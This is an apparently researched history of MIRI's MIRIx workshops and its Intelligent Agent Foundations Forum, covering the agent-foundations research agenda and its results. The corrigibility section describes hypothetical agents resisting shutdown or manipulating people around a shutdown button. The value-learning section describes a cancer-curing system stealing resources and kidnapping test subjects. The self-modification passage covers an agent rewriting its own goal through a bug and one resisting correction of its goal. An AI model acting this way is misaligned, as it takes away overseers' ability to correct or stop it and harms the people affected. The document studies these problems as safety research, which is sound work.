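# The MIRIx workshops and the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

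## Why MIRI looked for outside researchers, and the problems it set them

The MIRIx workshops and the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum were projects of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI used them to try to get people outside its staff working on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of building highly capable AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. From May 2014 MIRI paid the expenses of workshops that outsiders organised, and in March 2015 it opened the forum, a website for technical results, to outside contributors. The AI Alignment Forum, run by the team behind the group blog LessWrong, replaced the forum in 2018.

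According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009. MIRI wrote in its *2013 in Review* that it put most of its effort from 2006 until early 2013 into outreach of this kind.

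MIRI then sold the Summit, spun off its rationality training to a separate organisation and took its present name. In April 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less outreach and concentrate on mathematical research into "Friendly AI", its term for a self-improving AI with humane values. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, which had more prestige than MIRI, had begun to do the outreach. Mathematics also seemed easier to give to outside researchers, because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing anyone's views about the future of AI. MIRI noted with some pride that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on one of its drafts within hours.

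Events in the rest of 2013 only partly supported this. At the end of the year, MIRI reported that exposure to the problems had led to less independent work than it had hoped. The strong researchers it approached most often complained that the work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of understanding. The people who had contributed most already saw the problems as AI safety problems, which suggested that being a good mathematician was not enough.

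MIRI finished 2013 with five full-time employees, four in operations and one, Yudkowsky, in research. In its review of 2014, MIRI wrote that it had begun that year with several open problems identified but "very few people available to do the work". It hired two more researchers, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in April. MIRI wrote in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) that no other organisation offered full-time jobs in this research. Anyone else who took it up would have to fit it around a degree or another job, and most of the people at MIRI's 2013 workshops were graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers. MIRI gave the shortage of people as its main reason for starting MIRIx and for writing down, in one place, what it wanted people to work on.

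### The technical agenda

That document, the technical agenda, came out on 23 December 2014, and MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers, one for each problem area. MIRI later retitled the agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain how they chose the problems. They wanted problems on which people could make progress immediately and which few others were studying. The solutions had to help with alignment in particular, and the work had to be something nobody could safely leave to an AI system.

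Soares and Fallenstein based their case for doing theory first on an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do that search, but a programmer can use the idea of the tree to understand what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for intelligence in general before anyone built a system that needed it.

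A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, the LessWrong post that announced the agenda, doubted that this order was possible. The commenter thought that safety and capability had to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype would help immensely in thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein concede in the agenda that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but they consider making no preparations the larger risk.

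### Decision theory and logical counterfactuals

According to the textbook account, an agent chooses well by working out what would happen if it took each available action, then taking the one with the best outcome. This becomes unclear when the agent is a deterministic program, because its output is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 2 and 3, and only one of its "available" actions will ever happen. A logical counterfactual is a statement of what would follow if a deterministic program gave an output that it does not in fact give. In 2014 nobody had a satisfactory theory of which logical counterfactuals are correct.

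*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the trouble using the example of a program that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The program has access to its own source code and to that of its small world, which pays out whichever bill the program picks. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the output is 5 the payout is x, and if the output is 10 the payout is y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. Given a long enough search, the program always takes the five dollars, even though the procedure looks like a roundabout way of taking the ten.

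The reason is that formal logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its premise is false, regardless of what follows. Let P be the sentence "if the output is 5 the payout is 5, and if the output is 10 the payout is 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The program eventually finds it, and since 5 is more than 0, it outputs 5.
2. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because its premise, that the output is 10, is false.
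3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the program can prove this much about itself.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that a system able to prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. The proof therefore exists, the program finds it, and it takes the five dollars.

Probability theory doesn't easily solve the problem. The probability of a good payout given that the program takes the ten is the probability of both together, divided by the probability that it takes the ten. Once the program can work out that it won't take the ten, this becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

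The problem is harder when other agents are involved. Suppose a program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory, the academic standard, evaluates an action only by what it physically causes, so it treats the copy's choice as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Defecting is better for every p, so both copies defect and get 1 when they could have had 2.

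Many decision theorists accept this result. Soares and Fallenstein reject it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) because two runs of the same program must give the same output. They want a counterfactual in which changing the program's output also changes the output of every copy. It is unclear what counts as a copy. The agenda raises the cases of the same algorithm written in another programming language and an opponent that matches the agent only 98% of the time, but it resolves neither.

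### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, someone who has a program's source code but has not run it is uncertain about its output, which is a mathematical fact. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty. The output follows from the code, so every claim about it must have a probability of 0 or 1, as though the person had already done the computation.

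Malo Bourgon (2016), MIRI's chief operating officer, gives two conditions for probabilities to be "sensible". Suppose that a program will print a single digit after a very long run. "It outputs a 3" and "it outputs a 7" can't both be true, so their probabilities must add up to at most 1, even for someone who can check neither. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 meet this requirement, but 0.6 and 0.5 don't. A person who held the second pair would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is 3, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on 7, spending $1.10 on tickets that can return at most $1.

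The other condition concerns patterns that nobody has proved. Someone who has looked at many digits of pi will have seen 3 and 8 appear about equally often, and should expect this to continue even before having a proof. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* explains that, by the same reasoning, the claim that some very distant digit of pi is a 7 should get a probability of roughly 10%. It is not obvious how one method could meet both conditions, since the first comes from logical relations between claims and the second from counting.

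### World-models and reflective oracles

The standard mathematical picture of learning, which Ray Solomonoff set out in 1964, puts the learner outside the world. The learner watches a stream of data, considers every computable process that might have produced it, and favours the simpler ones. A real agent is part of the world it is trying to model, and smaller than that world. Goals cause a further difficulty. The agenda gives the example of an agent whose task is to produce diamond, specified as an arrangement of atoms. If the agent's model of the world comes to use quantum physics, there has to be a way to identify the atoms in that model.

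The world may also contain other agents that are modelling this one. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails; the first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's source code. They cannot both predict perfectly, because whichever player was going to lose would foresee it and switch. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

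*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposed a way round this. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that takes a program and a number p, and reports whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This avoids a paradox when a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 more than half the time, and then does the opposite. The oracle gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.

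### Self-trust, corrigibility and value learning

Vingean reflection, which MIRI named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, concerns an agent that improves itself or builds a successor smarter than itself. The agent cannot check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It needs a more general basis for trust, and the natural one is that the successor reasons in the same way and that this way of reasoning is sound. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on such a system cannot prove that a successor using the same system reasons soundly. *Welcome, new contributors!*, the post that opened the forum to outsiders, mentions that one fix introduces a new fault, which lets an agent put off acting forever.

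A corrigible agent tolerates or assists correction from outside. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets at least four requirements for such an agent. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new agents. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist correction, since it can achieve very little once it is turned off.

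They study this through a shutdown button. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from its ordinary task, and its designers award it 4 points for shutting down when somebody presses the button. The agent then has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the award is 20 points, it has a reason to alarm people into pressing the button. Making the two amounts equal removes both incentives in the simplest model. But the designers also want any successors the agent builds to obey the button, and they want the agent to otherwise get on with its work. Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all their conditions.

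Value learning, the last area, is about giving the agent the right goal. Soares and Fallenstein describe a system built to cure cancer that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects. Its designers wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but writing out everything that phrase covers is hopeless, so the system would have to learn it. But it could learn the wrong lesson from examples. If it sees many pictures of happy people labelled "good", the simplest lesson may be that humans value human-shaped things that look happy, and it might start making animatronic dolls.

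### Where the work happened before MIRIx

A newcomer who wanted to join in at the start of 2014 had three places to try.

MIRI held the first of its own workshops in November 2012, when four people spent a week together and produced a new kind of probabilistic logic. Five more workshops in 2013 brought in 35 researchers in total. Places were scarce. Between June and December 2013 MIRI received 227 serious applications. By the end of the year it had judged 60 of the applicants promising, with 47 still to process, and 23 of the 60 had attended a workshop. Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials, but MIRI admitted in mid-2014 that people who had not followed the research for a long time still found it hard to contribute, and needed better tutorials and more time to think. MIRI therefore kept its research workshops mostly for "veterans", and held only one in 2014, the year it most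 wanted new people.

The second place was an email list on decision theory, which grew out of a workshop in March 2010. It is probably the best evidence MIRI had that outsiders could do this work. MIRI credited the list with much of the recent progress in its approach to decision theory, and most of that progress came from people it did not employ, such as Wei Dai, Vladimir Slepnev and Stuart Armstrong. But the list was closed, so a student who had never heard of it could not come across it, read the discussion or reply.

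Anyone could read LessWrong, and MIRI published descriptions of open problems there, but the blog also covered human rationality and many other subjects, so newcomers had to pick out the mathematics from the rest. When MIRI opened its own forum, it ruled human rationality, effective altruism and general futurism off-topic unless a post applied them directly to the research. It wanted a site that would keep to the technical problems and that new contributors could find and join on their own.

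## The MIRIx workshops, 2014 to 2024

The first MIRIx workshop took place before MIRI had a programme of that name. In December 2013 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described an idea about logical uncertainty to Abram Demski, an acquaintance from the local LessWrong meetup. Demski had published a paper on the same problem in 2012. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant attributes the meeting to luck, since Demski was almost the only other person trying to do the same thing.

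In April 2014 the two of them and a few others held their own workshop in Los Angeles. Garrabrant had not yet contacted MIRI, even to apply for one of its workshops. The group called its events something like "mini MIRI workshops" until MIRI asked it to stop using the name, which implied that MIRI ran them. MIRI suggested "MIRIx" instead, after TEDx, the talks that local organisers run under a licence from TED.

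### What MIRI offered

MIRI (2014) announced the programme on 29 May. It invited mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers to organise their own workshops, and offered to reimburse their expenses. A workshop could be as simple as some friends reading MIRI papers together, eating snacks, scribbling on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or it could be a research workshop of several days on one approach. An organiser had only to apply, and MIRI would then work out the details and send some tips. In some cases it would also send a research fellow to the group's first meeting to give tutorials and answer questions, or have one join over Skype.

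On the programme's web page, MIRI gave three reasons for funding MIRIx: to get more people thinking about AI safety problems, to find researchers to invite to its own workshops, and to find researchers to hire. MIRI also wanted its staff researchers to spend more of 2014 writing up results and recruiting, and MIRIx groups could meet without them.

### How large the programme was

By March 2015, ten months after the launch, there were 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one workshop, more than twice as many as came to MIRI's own workshops in 2013. The comparison favors MIRIx, though, because it counts someone who came to one afternoon of reading the same as someone who spent a week on a problem.

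MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015, according to Malo Bourgon. If the number of groups stayed near 14, that is two or three events per group, so most groups either met rarely or met without asking for money. For 2016 MIRI reported only that it had supported "dozens" of events. It does not seem to have published the programme's cost or a count for any later year.

The last list on the programme's page has 15 groups in ten countries, from Fort Collins, Colorado, to Kagoshima, Japan. The Waterloo group, active in 2015, is not on it, so there was some turnover.

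### Waterloo and Oxford

Sam Eisenstat organised a workshop at the University of Waterloo, in Canada, on 7 February 2015, and reported on it to the local LessWrong mailing list that night. Four people came. Eisenstat's *MIRIxUW workshop report* (2015) lists three readings, by Benja Fallenstein, Paul Christiano and Demski, all on how to assign probabilities to logical statements. The group spent most of the time on Christiano's paper.

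The reading was difficult. By Eisenstat's count, the work drew on five fields: first-order logic, computability theory, two kinds of information theory, and semidefinite programming, a branch of optimisation. The group had to work out what a Bregman divergence is (a way of measuring how far apart two sets of probabilities are) and why Christiano would want to optimise it when updating beliefs. Eisenstat concluded that logic was the most important subject for members to learn and offered to lecture on it. The report also mentions a textbook that Nate Soares recommended, but Eisenstat had read only a few chapters and declined to endorse it.

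That afternoon, Eisenstat also explained to the others why some priors closely related to Fallenstein's, the probabilities her method starts from, are "dogmatic", and conjectured that hers is too. In the usual sense of the word, a dogmatic prior gives some claim that could be true a probability of zero. Evidence can never raise that probability, because updating multiplies it, and zero times anything is zero.

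The Oxford workshop drew a very different group. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the university, hosted it with MIRI to develop the technical agenda for AI safety. According to FHI, the participants included its director Nick Bostrom, the philosopher Toby Ord, Christiano, and Mark Gubrud of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They produced research ideas, comments on topics already in the agenda, and thoughts on how to set an agenda. Most of them already worked on such questions professionally, so the workshop probably did little to further MIRI's aim of exposing new people to the problems.

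### Los Angeles and the Benford test

Garrabrant and Demski's group began with the proposal that had brought them together. The method was to start from a set of probabilities, find sentences whose probabilities should add up to one but don't, and repeatedly shift them towards a total of one. The group abandoned it after finding that observing one sentence could drastically lower the probability of another when it shouldn't. In August 2014 the two visited MIRI, where they discussed what probability to give the claim that some very late digit of pi is a 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant set the group a new problem, the Benford test.

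The name comes from Benford's law. In many collections of numbers, the share that begin with the digit d is log10(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 4.6% for 9. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. A number begins with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is between 0 and log10(2) (about 0.301). Each multiplication by 3 adds the same irrational amount to the logarithm, so over many powers the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 30.1% of them fall in that range.

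*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) applies this to a sequence of powers of 3 that soon become too large to compute. The first is 3↑3, which is 27, and the second is 3↑↑3, which is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. The third, 3↑↑↑3, is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high. Probably nobody will ever know its first digit. Someone who has to quickly estimate the probability that this digit is 1 can do no better than log10(2), or about 0.30103.

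The test requires an algorithm to do the same. The algorithm receives a number N and must give a probability for the Nth sentence in a list of all sentences of set theory, within a time limit that depends on N. It passes if its probabilities for "the first digit is a 1" approach 0.30103 as the sequence goes on.

A programmer could cheat by writing 0.30103 into the code, so the paper also has a generalised test, which covers every sequence of sentences whose truth looks like the tosses of a biased coin. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p. Roughly, a share p of the sentences are true, and no short, fast program can pick out a subset with a noticeably different share. If a program of k bits picks out m sentences, the share of true ones has to be within c × k × √(log log m) / √m of p, where c is a constant. That is about as far as real coin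 tosses would stray. The sequence "1 is even", "2 is even", "3 is even" and so on fails this condition because, although half of the sentences are true, a very short program can pick out exactly the true ones.

The algorithm that passes works by looking for a good reference class.

1. It tries short programs as descriptions of a class that the sentence might belong to.
2. It looks at earlier members of each class that it can prove or disprove in the time available, and works out what share of them are true.
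3. It then searches for subsets of the class in which the share is different. If it finds one, the class is a poor guide.
4. It settles on a class that is simple and survives this search, and its answer is close to the share of true sentences in that class.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the answers converge to p on every irreducible pattern. The algorithm therefore passes the original test if the 3↑↑↑3 sequence is irreducible, which they conjecture but do not prove. Another fast-growing sequence that followed Benford's law would work equally well in its place. An approach that seems more natural, modelled on Solomonoff's theory of learning, fails the test. Garrabrant (2015) found this surprising and wrote it up in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*.

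Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) concede in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, the conference version, that the algorithm is far too slow to use. They say its main drawback is that its probabilities need not obey the laws of probability, even with unlimited computing power. The algorithm learns from patterns but does nothing to make the probabilities of logically related claims consistent with each other. The 2015 paper ends by asking whether one method could do both.

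Garrabrant found the answer in February 2016, on the way to work at MIRI. An algorithm has both properties if no gambler who starts with a finite sum can win unlimited money by betting against its probabilities. This idea became logical induction, which MIRI described as possibly its most significant technical result to date. Evan Lloyd, a co-author of the Benford paper, presented it at a conference in New York that July. MIRI wrote in a newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, that Lloyd had "represented MIRIxLosAngeles" there.

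### Canberra

The Canberra group has the best-documented output after Los Angeles. Researchers at the Australian National University published two papers and, in the acknowledgements, traced the work to a MIRIx workshop.

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider agents that are part of their environment and make a series of decisions. Causal decision theory ignores anything an action does not physically cause, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. Evidential decision theory, its main rival, also treats the action as evidence about the world. Everitt and colleagues found that evidential decision theory has two versions when an agent makes more than one decision, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole plan as evidence. Causal decision theory has only one version, because a causal agent never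 treats its own actions as evidence.

One of their examples involves a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Petting the kitten is pleasant and does no harm, but it is evidence of infection, so both kinds of evidential agent would refuse. The agent that looks only at its next action goes to the doctor, but the agent that treats its whole plan as evidence notices at the start that it would not pet a kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor.

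The causal theory also does badly on Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to also take a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. A causal agent takes both, since its choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and it usually finds that box empty. Everitt and colleagues let the agent first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. If the causal agent can sign before the prediction, it does, and it ends up with about $700,000. An agent willing to take one box without the contract would have had the full million. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer, and that their framework leaves out the logical link between two copies of a program, which is the problem MIRI most wanted solved.

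The second paper is about agents that can rewrite themselves. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns up to one point at each step, depending on how it plays. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its own goal with "always score 1". Whether it uses the bug depends on how its designers wrote the calculation of future value:

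- An agent that scores the future by whatever goal it will have then makes the change, because a perfect score at every step is the highest total possible.
- An agent that does not foresee how a change would affect its later behaviour is indifferent, and might damage itself by accident.
- An agent that foresees the effects and scores them by its present goal leaves the goal alone, since a future self that was content with any result would play worse chess.

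Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent of the last kind, if it starts out choosing optimally, will only ever make harmless changes to itself. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal agent leaves itself unmodified. But if the designers got the original goal wrong, this agent will resist their attempts to fix it, which is the opposite of corrigibility.

### Whether MIRIx found recruits

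MIRI planned to turn workshop participants into researchers. By March 2015 it was inviting promising participants to its summer workshops and had begun paying particularly productive ones for part-time remote research.

Garrabrant is the strongest case. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that passed the Benford test, which his group had been trying to do for about six months, and he asked MIRI for a summer job writing it up. MIRI made him a contractor instead. He went to his first MIRI workshop in May and the summer fellows programme in July, and joined the staff full-time in December. Bourgon credits that summer's events with directly leading to the job offer. They may well have led to the offer, but Garrabrant was already working for MIRI before he attended any of them. It is also hard to credit the MIRIx programme, since his group was meeting before the programme existed. The group gave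 him collaborators and a problem to work on, and it would probably have done so without MIRI's money.

The other cases are less clear. After the Waterloo workshop, Eisenstat refuted a conjecture of Garrabrant's about logical counterfactuals, and MIRI included this in its account of its 2015 research. But Eisenstat was already explaining dogmatic priors to the rest of the group in February, and so had evidently learned the subject elsewhere. MIRI's list gives Vanessa Kosoy as a contact for the Tel Aviv group, and Kosoy was a paid MIRI research associate in 2015. But the list is from a later date, and Kosoy may have joined the group after starting work for MIRI. James Cook did move from MIRIx to a MIRI contract in early 2015, but the job was to run and expand MIRIx.

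So the groups seem to have helped people who were already interested to keep going, but there is much less evidence that they turned newcomers into researchers.

### The field guide and the end of the programme

In 2019 MIRI published the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which set out what it had learned about running research groups. The guide was written with MIRIx in mind, and MIRI noted in its announcement that groups in Irvine, Seattle and Vancouver were starting up or looking for members. The guide opens with the example of a solid iron cube one metre on a side. The cube weighs about 16,000 pounds, so about 150 people should be strong enough to move it, but only about ten can get their hands on it at once. MIRI hoped the groups would let more people contribute to alignment research, and did not want to become the authority on how to think about alignment.

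Its main advice is to try to contribute before feeling qualified, because there is always more to read and people who wait may never start. A group should list what its members find confusing, pick the question they find most interesting, and keep restating it more precisely until it is a claim that is definitely true or false. Less than half of the group's meetings, ideally less than a third, should centre on existing material. By this standard, the Los Angeles group was a good model because it struggled for a long time with a question of its own, and the Waterloo workshop, with its three readings, was a poor one.

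Much of the rest of the guide is practical. It advises an organiser to start with one or two other people, add three to six at the first large meeting, and elect a president there. In discussion, one person should try to convey an idea while another tries to understand it by restating it and asking questions. Criticism should wait until the idea is clear. The guide recommends high standards for membership, because turning somebody away is less awkward than letting the group fall apart. It also suggests working out what a 15% improvement in the group's thinking would be worth before deciding how much to spend on snacks.

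The organiser of an AI safety meetup in Paris commented that one of its sessions became lively only after the discussion switched from explaining a paper to asking a question everyone cared about. The comment also shows a difficulty with the advice. None of the people at that session, who included a computer science PhD and a former olympiad competitor, could describe the basic set-up of reinforcement learning, which they needed to ask good questions about the paper. A researcher who reviewed the guide liked it but disagreed slightly with the advice to follow one's curiosity, because there are ways to check whether an idea is promising for alignment.

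MIRI now states on the programme's page that MIRIx "has been discontinued as of 2024", but gives no reason. That year, MIRI wrote in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. By the summer it had closed its agent foundations team, as Demski (2024) recounts in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. This would have left little purpose for a programme meant to find researchers to join that work.

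## The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, its rules and its research

MIRI's forum began in late 2014 as a private site without a name. Vladimir Slepnev, one of the outsiders on the closed decision theory list, provided the initial impetus, and Benja Fallenstein set the site up with help from Elliott Jin. In the opening post, *Welcome!*, Fallenstein explained that anyone could read the forum but only invited people could post or comment, and asked for suggestions for a name.

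The forum was partly a way for MIRI to publish its own results faster. Some were easy to write up, but a stand-alone report would also have had to explain why they mattered, which the forum's readers already knew. Fallenstein planned to post on four such topics within two weeks: the work that became reflective oracles, a new version of the shutdown-button proposal, an idea for AI systems that make predictions without manipulating the people who read those predictions, and a theorem about decision theory.

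The theorem concerns "fair" decision problems, roughly those where the payout depends on what an agent does and not on how its code is written. Every decision theory fails on some fair problem. For example, a designer can work out which action a theory recommends and pay only for a different one. This problem is fair because any agent that takes the other action gets the money, but an agent that follows the theory never does. Fallenstein showed that, for every provably fair problem, an agent that searches for proofs of what each action would lead to succeeds if it can search for long enough proofs.

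MIRI opened the site to the public on 18 March 2015 as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Its launch notice listed eight of the existing posts, by six people. Two of the six, Slepnev and Paul Christiano, did not work for MIRI. Within four days the forum also had three digests of earlier work for newcomers.

### How a newcomer got in

Academics whom MIRI sent to LessWrong wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory. MIRI modelled admission to its own forum on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, and Hacker News, where programmers share links. The founders of MathOverflow gave advice.

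Admission worked as follows:

1. A newcomer signed in with a Facebook account, which kept out most spam.
2. The newcomer could then post a link to work published elsewhere, such as on a personal blog, or leave a comment. At first only members could see either one.
3. Once one member had Liked the contribution, other members could reply to it.
4. After a second Like, everyone could see it.
5. If the link led to good original work by the newcomer, the administrators granted membership, with the right to post, comment and Like.

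A newcomer needed only two Likes, but only members could give them, so the newcomer depended on a small group of people noticing the work. Early users found other problems. One pointed out that many productive researchers in Oxford had no Facebook account. MIRI agreed that it should add a Google login, but it was short of developer time. Another user's link had become public after two Likes, but that user's replies under it were still hidden. This user reasonably worried that hiding comments would discourage the new people the forum was meant to attract.

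### The dispute over scope

Under the original rules, recent advances in AI and machine learning were off-topic, as was anything that nobody could yet usefully formalise. Readers on LessWrong objected to both exclusions. One said the second would stop people from discussing how to formalise a problem and might encourage them to present vague ideas as mathematics. Another was astonished that an AI forum would exclude AI, called it an ivory tower, and refused to take part.

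MIRI's revised text of *Welcome, new contributors!* excludes "general advances" in machine learning and "non-technical philosophizing" unless a post applies them directly to a more relevant subject.

The critic who had called the forum an ivory tower objected more deeply that much of MIRI's theory assumed unlimited computing power. The standard example is AIXI, a model of an ideal agent that learns by Solomonoff's method and maximises its reward. No real computer can run it. The critic thought that all the difficulty of building an intelligent system lay in what AIXI leaves out. The critic also thought that the first superintelligent systems would probably combine many special-purpose techniques, so a safety result about an AIXI-like agent might not apply to them at all. The critic suggested starting with something useful, such as a recommendation engine that would not show whisky advertisements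 to alcoholics.

The main reply came from a master's student in AI who was also working for MIRI. The student said that small-scale work on values like this would be on topic, as would a post on whether deep learning can learn human values. The forum did include work that used machine learning theory. For example, *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* discusses what the theory can guarantee about learned concepts and what that means for safety, since such concepts may fail in new environments.

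The student argued that the problem is easier with unlimited computing power, so people who can't solve that version won't have much to say about the harder one. Results from the easier version might also carry over, because a researcher can design a system around a component that predicts well without knowing how the component works, just as a programmer can use a learning algorithm without thinking about the compiler. The student added that Alan Turing had developed the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed. The critic answered that Charles Babbage had designed one nearly a century before Turing.

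They also disagreed about how soon human-level AI would arrive. The critic expected it in 10 to 15 years, between 2025 and 2030, and thought this kind of theory would be useless until it was nearly complete. The student thought such an early date fairly unlikely. Half-solutions might be worth having ready just in case, but the student did not know a good way to make them. This seems to be the weakest part of the reply, because without them the approach is useful only if there is enough time to finish it.

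### What people posted

According to Malo Bourgon, MIRI researchers and collaborators wrote 139 top-level posts in 2015, or between two and three a week. He does not count staff and outsiders separately. Most of the regular contributors he names were already working for MIRI or receiving money from it, so the total is little help in estimating how many newcomers the admission system brought in. MIRI gave no count in its review of 2016.

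The posts covered most of the technical agenda. Stuart Armstrong wrote about ways to control an AI system and about how agents with a reflective oracle would play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant extended superrationality to arbitrary games. Superrationality is the idea that players who know they reason alike should choose as if they were making one decision. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen studied which kinds of self-reference are possible for an agent that assigns probabilities to its own beliefs, and later compiled an index of the forum's decision theory posts.

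Progress was uneven. Corrigibility was a medium priority in 2015, and the forum had a digest on it. But Bourgon reported only small repairs to earlier proposals, and thought the problem might be harder than MIRI had assumed or might have to wait for a better theory of logical uncertainty.

### A conjecture about proof length

At MIRI's first workshop of 2015, Garrabrant proposed an informal conjecture that connected logical counterfactuals with the length of proofs. Sam Eisenstat, who had organised the Waterloo workshop, disproved it and then disproved a revised version.

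The program that chooses between five and ten dollars shows why proof length seemed promising. The bad claim there was "if the output is 10, the payout is 0", which is true only because the output is not 10. The sensible claim, "if the output is 10, the payout is 10", has a very short proof because it follows directly from the code of the program's world. If proving the bad claim requires first proving that the program won't output 10, and that proof is long, then the bad claim's proof will be long too. This suggests a rule of trusting an "if" claim when its proof is much shorter than any proof that its premise is false.

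The rule fails in cases like this one. Suppose a program searches a very long time for a contradiction in arithmetic. If it finds one, it takes the ten dollars, and otherwise it takes the five. Its world runs the same search and pays nothing if a contradiction turns up, and otherwise pays whatever the program picked.

- There is a short proof that if the program takes the ten, it gets nothing. If it takes the ten, it must have found a contradiction. The world must then have found one as well, and so it pays nothing.
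- There is no comparably short proof in arithmetic that the program won't take the ten. Such a proof would have to show that the search finds no contradiction, and the longer the search, the longer the proof has to be.

The rule therefore implies that the program would get nothing if it took the ten. This seems wrong, since arithmetic is presumably consistent and taking a different banknote wouldn't change that. The program should expect ten dollars. The proof is short because the program's choice is evidence about the search, not because the choice affects it. An agent using evidential decision theory makes the same mistake when it refuses to pet the kitten.

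MIRI eventually rejected the approaches to counterfactuals it had based on proof length, although its researchers still thought about them some. Garrabrant, Eisenstat and three others had not yet formally published their results on logical counterfactuals when Bourgon reviewed the year. A journal would probably not have printed a failed conjecture like this one, but newcomers could read about it on the forum.

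### From posts to papers

Research on reflective oracles spread furthest beyond the forum. By the end of 2015, it had led to two papers, one on game theory and one describing a version of AIXI that could reason about other AIXIs.

Jan Leike, a co-author of the Canberra paper on decision theory, then used reflective oracles with Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein to solve the grain of truth problem. Players in a repeated game learn by watching each other, but this can fail if a player assigns zero probability to what an opponent is actually doing. Solving the problem requires a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to players from the set. Reflective oracles provide such a set, and players who use it can come close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The result appeared at a leading AI conference in 2016.

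Kosoy's optimal estimators are a separate approach to logical uncertainty. An optimal estimator is a reasonably fast algorithm that guesses answers that would take too long to compute, and no other reasonably fast algorithm has a noticeably lower average error. Kosoy proved that these guesses obey versions of many ordinary laws of probability. Much of this work was on the forum in 2015, but the paper did not come out until December 2016.

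### What outsiders made of the research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on risks from AI, reviewed five recent results that MIRI had picked as its best. One was an unpublished draft by Kosoy, so the review partly covered work from the forum. Reflective oracles were not on the list, because Open Philanthropy preferred results by newer staff and wanted to avoid work co-written by Christiano, one of its advisers. Four advisers and eight outside academics wrote reviews, and one staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

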